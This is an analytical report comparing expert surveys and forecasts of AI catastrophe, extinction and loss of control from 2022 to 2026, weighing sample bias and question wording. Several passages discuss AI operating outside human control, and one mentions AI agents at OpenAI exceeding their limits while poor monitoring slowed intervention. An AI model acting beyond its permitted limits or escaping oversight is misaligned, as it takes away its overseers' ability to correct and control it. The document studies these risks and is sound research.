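MIT's summary, *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, argues that most established systems for managing risk would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years as intolerable. This conclusion depends on the 10% being roughly right, and the paper describes its figures as summaries of belief, not calibrated frequencies. The participants were specialists in AI risk with no tested forecasting record, and some had nominated themselves. The researchers also gave them AI-written summaries of other people's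 comments alongside the comments themselves, so a slanted summary could have influenced later answers.

Repeated rounds can clear up misunderstandings, but they cannot correct for who joined the panel. Comparing the two scenarios may be more useful than looking at either set of probabilities alone, because the same people used the same scale for both. The experts expected modest safeguards to cut the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI by nearly half. This comparison is still approximate, since each expert could imagine different safeguards.

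### What forecasters said in May and June 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel surveys AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting tournaments). *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports the panel's ninth wave, which ran from 19 May to 10 June and included questions about events of very different sizes.

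The smaller event was an AI-driven incident that kills at least 50 people or causes $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median expert gave this a 62% chance and the median superforecaster 70%, compared with 35% for the public. Forecasters most often expected it to come from errors that AI introduced into critical infrastructure, or from cyberattacks. Either could happen while people still controlled the AI system.

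The larger event was a catastrophe caused by AI in which more than 10% of the world's population dies within five years. Experts estimated its probability under two scenarios for AI progress up to 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant. In the rapid one, it can match or surpass the best people at mental and physical tasks.

| Catastrophe by | Median expert, slow progress | Median expert, rapid progress |
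|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

When forecasters assumed rapid progress, their estimates were five times as high for 2050 and 2100, and more than 12 times as high for 2030. Both optimists and pessimists said this was because faster progress leaves society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether smaller disasters would serve as warnings and prompt governments to act before a catastrophe of this size. The panel closed a month before the Hugging Face attack, so its answers do not show whether forecasters think that incident was such a warning.

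None of the results the institute highlights is about loss of control itself. A war fought with AI weapons under human command could count as a catastrophe if it killed enough people, but a permanent loss of political power in which nobody died would not.

The panel's estimates are much lower than the Delphi study's, even for events that seem easier to reach. Forecasters gave a one-in-four chance that the smaller event, if it happens, will happen by 2031. Multiplying this by the experts' 62% chance that it happens gives about 16% by that date, although medians do not combine exactly. The Delphi experts gave a 21.5% chance of catastrophe from dangerous capabilities alone by 2030, with a threshold of a million deaths instead of 50.

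Part of the gap comes from how the studies count harm. The panel asked about a single event, whereas Delphi participants could add up five years of losses. The FBI recorded nearly $21 billion in cybercrime losses in 2025, so five years at that rate would exceed $100 billion, although AI would be responsible for only some of it. The Delphi study also counted harms such as democratic collapse, and it reported means, which a few high answers can raise.

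One advantage of forecasting panels is that people can check some of their forecasts within a few years. The median expert and the median superforecaster both gave a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict an AI system's initial release on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June, two days after the panel closed, the US government suspended foreigners' access to two Anthropic models. The institute did not count this because both models were already public. Such strict rules make it possible to score forecasts fairly, but they help less with a question about 2100, which nobody can score for decades.

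### The 2022 Persuasion Tournament

The earlier Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which Karger and colleagues ran in 2022, used the same definition of catastrophe. Participants worked in teams and spent months trying to persuade one another, but this did little to close the gap between AI experts and superforecasters. The experts gave a median 12% chance that AI would cause such a catastrophe by 2100, and the superforecasters gave about 2%. For human extinction caused by AI, the medians were 3% and 0.38%.

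Individual estimates varied much more than the medians suggest. Excluding seven people who answered exactly zero, the middle 90% of estimates for extinction ranged from about one in a million to 37%.

Superforecasters earned their reputation mainly on questions that resolved within a year or two, such as who would win an election. That record is a good reason to trust them on near-term events, but it does not show that they can judge a technology with few precedents. AI experts know the technology better, but people who already fear it may be more likely to study its dangers. The tournament could not determine which group was right.

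The experts' estimate in 2022 was 12%. In 2026, experts gave estimates of 2% to 10%, depending on whether progress was slow or rapid. The 2022 figure is slightly higher, even though AI became far more capable in those four years. However, the panels had different members and the 2022 estimate did not assume a particular speed of progress, so the comparison cannot show whether anyone changed their mind.

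### How the choice of people affects the result

In February 2026, the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders in existential risk work, surveyed attendees. Fifty-nine agreed to share their answers. Their median estimate of the probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%, and the middle half of answers ran from 14% to 50%.

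This figure is five times the 5% median that AI researchers gave in an AI Impacts survey for extinction or similar disempowerment from future AI advances. The questions were not identical, but much of the difference probably comes from who answered them. Suppose 90% of researchers put the risk at 5%, and the other 10% put it at 25% and so choose to work on it. A survey of all researchers would find a median of 5%, while a survey of only those who work on the risk would find 25%, and both results would be accurate for the people asked.

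The summit respondents also meant different things by disempowerment. One put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, which they did not think would necessarily make the future bad. Another would not count it as disempowerment if people deliberately handed power to successors that shared many of their values. The 25% therefore combines outcomes that respondents would judge very differently.

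*AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 111 people, 87% of whom serve or have served in the US government. Nearly half have worked in the Defense Department, according to *Dozens of current, former officials see at least a 10% chance humans* (DiMolfetta, 2026). The survey closed on 15 July, the day before Hugging Face disclosed the attack on its systems.

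The median respondent gave a 33% chance that AI would operate outside human control within ten years. The middle half of answers ranged from 15% to 75%, which suggests that respondents interpreted the phrase differently, disagreed about the facts, or both. While 87% gave this outcome at least a 10% chance, only one in four gave at least a 10% chance to a global catastrophe caused by AI by 2050. Many evidently think AI could operate outside human control without causing a global catastrophe.

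Asked whether operators could detect an agent exceeding its limits, intervene and restore safe behaviour, 48% of the security professionals said this "depends entirely on implementation". Another 26% thought it would be difficult or impossible. The first answer fits what happened at OpenAI soon afterwards, where people could stop the agents but were slow to do so because monitoring was poor.

Like the summit, this group was not a random sample. More than 93% of respondents had already worked on AI policy, risk or strategy, and the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, supported the survey. According to the foreword, the sample size was designed to keep the group from being overly biased in either direction. A larger sample reduces chance variation but does not correct bias in who takes part.

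### Why the results should not be averaged

The table puts the main results side by side, with two from the surveys of AI researchers.

| Who answered | When | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasion Tournament: AI experts and superforecasters | 2022 | AI causes the death of more than 10% of people within five years, by 2100 | Medians of 12% and about 2% |
| AI Impacts: 661 AI researchers | October 2023 | Inability to control AI causes extinction or similar disempowerment, with no deadline | Median of 10% |
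| O'Donovan and colleagues: AI researchers, 3,718 answers | June–July 2024 | What one thing worries you most about AI? | 3% named existential risk |
| Saeri and colleagues: AI risk experts | September–November 2025 | AI pursuing its own goals causes over a million deaths, $100 billion in losses or comparable harm by 2030 | Mean of about 17% |
| Summit on Existential Security: 59 attendees | February 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 | Median of 25% |
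| Forecasting Research Institute: AI experts | May–June 2026 | AI causes the death of more than 10% of people within five years, by 2100 | Medians of 2% with slow progress and 10% with rapid progress |
| Forecasting Research Institute: AI experts and superforecasters | May–June 2026 | An AI-driven event kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050 | Medians of 62% and 70% |
| Tkeshelashvili and colleagues: 111 national security professionals | April–July 2026 | AI operates outside human control within ten years | Median of 33% |

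The 10%, 25% and 33% figures can't be meaningfully averaged because they describe outcomes of very different severity over different periods. The first has no deadline, the second runs to 2100 and the third covers ten years. The 3% figure can't be included either, because it is not a probability.

The studies are not fully independent either. Stephen Casper co-wrote both the 2026 Singapore Consensus and the Delphi paper, many of whose co-authors also took part as experts. When studies overlap like this, their agreement can provide less confirmation than it seems to.

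Comparisons within a single study are more reliable because more of the conditions stay the same. The Persuasion Tournament asked experts and superforecasters the same question, so differences in wording cannot explain the sixfold gap between their answers. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel asked experts about two speeds of progress, which shows how much they think speed matters. No study in the table makes a similar comparison for autonomy or communication.

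### What signatures can show

In May 2023, the Center for AI Safety, a US non-profit, published a one-sentence statement: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other ..." The more than 350 initial signatories included Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

The signatures showed that concern about extinction extended to leading scientists and to the companies building the technology, but not how likely the signatories thought extinction was. Someone who put the chance at 1% could sign, since even that may well deserve priority, and so could someone who put it at 50%. The sentence also doesn't specify a cause, so it covers people who use AI to make weapons as well as systems that escape control.

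*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that 1,171 employees of leading AI companies had signed by late July 2026, focuses more specifically on the automation of AI research. It warns that AI capabilities could accelerate "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". The signatories ask the US government to support an international effort to develop technical and governance tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They want governments and companies to have the option of slowing down, which they say the world currently lacks, but they do not ask for an immediate pause.

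The larger number of signatures does not show that concern has grown since 2023, because the two statements contain different requests and drew signatures from different groups. The share of employees who agree is also unknown. The 1,171 signers would be about 12% of eligible employees if the companies had 10,000, and about 3% if they had 40,000. People who did not sign may have disagreed, worried about their jobs or never seen the statement.

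Signatories can also agree on a text for different reasons. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote of a "deadly race" that people must slow down to survive. Laura Weidinger of Google stressed that AI should serve the public interest. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, signed partly to make it widely known that companies may need to coordinate. A public list suits this last purpose better than an anonymous survey, which can show that many people are worried but not which senior figures at rival companies would support coordination.

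The signatories include Anthropic's chief executive and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, who are well placed to describe the pressures on their own companies. The statement says that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone, which supports the argument that competition pushes developers to give AI systems more freedom than they otherwise would. This position is also convenient for executives, because it makes slowing down a task for governments and leaves their companies free to continue in the meantime.
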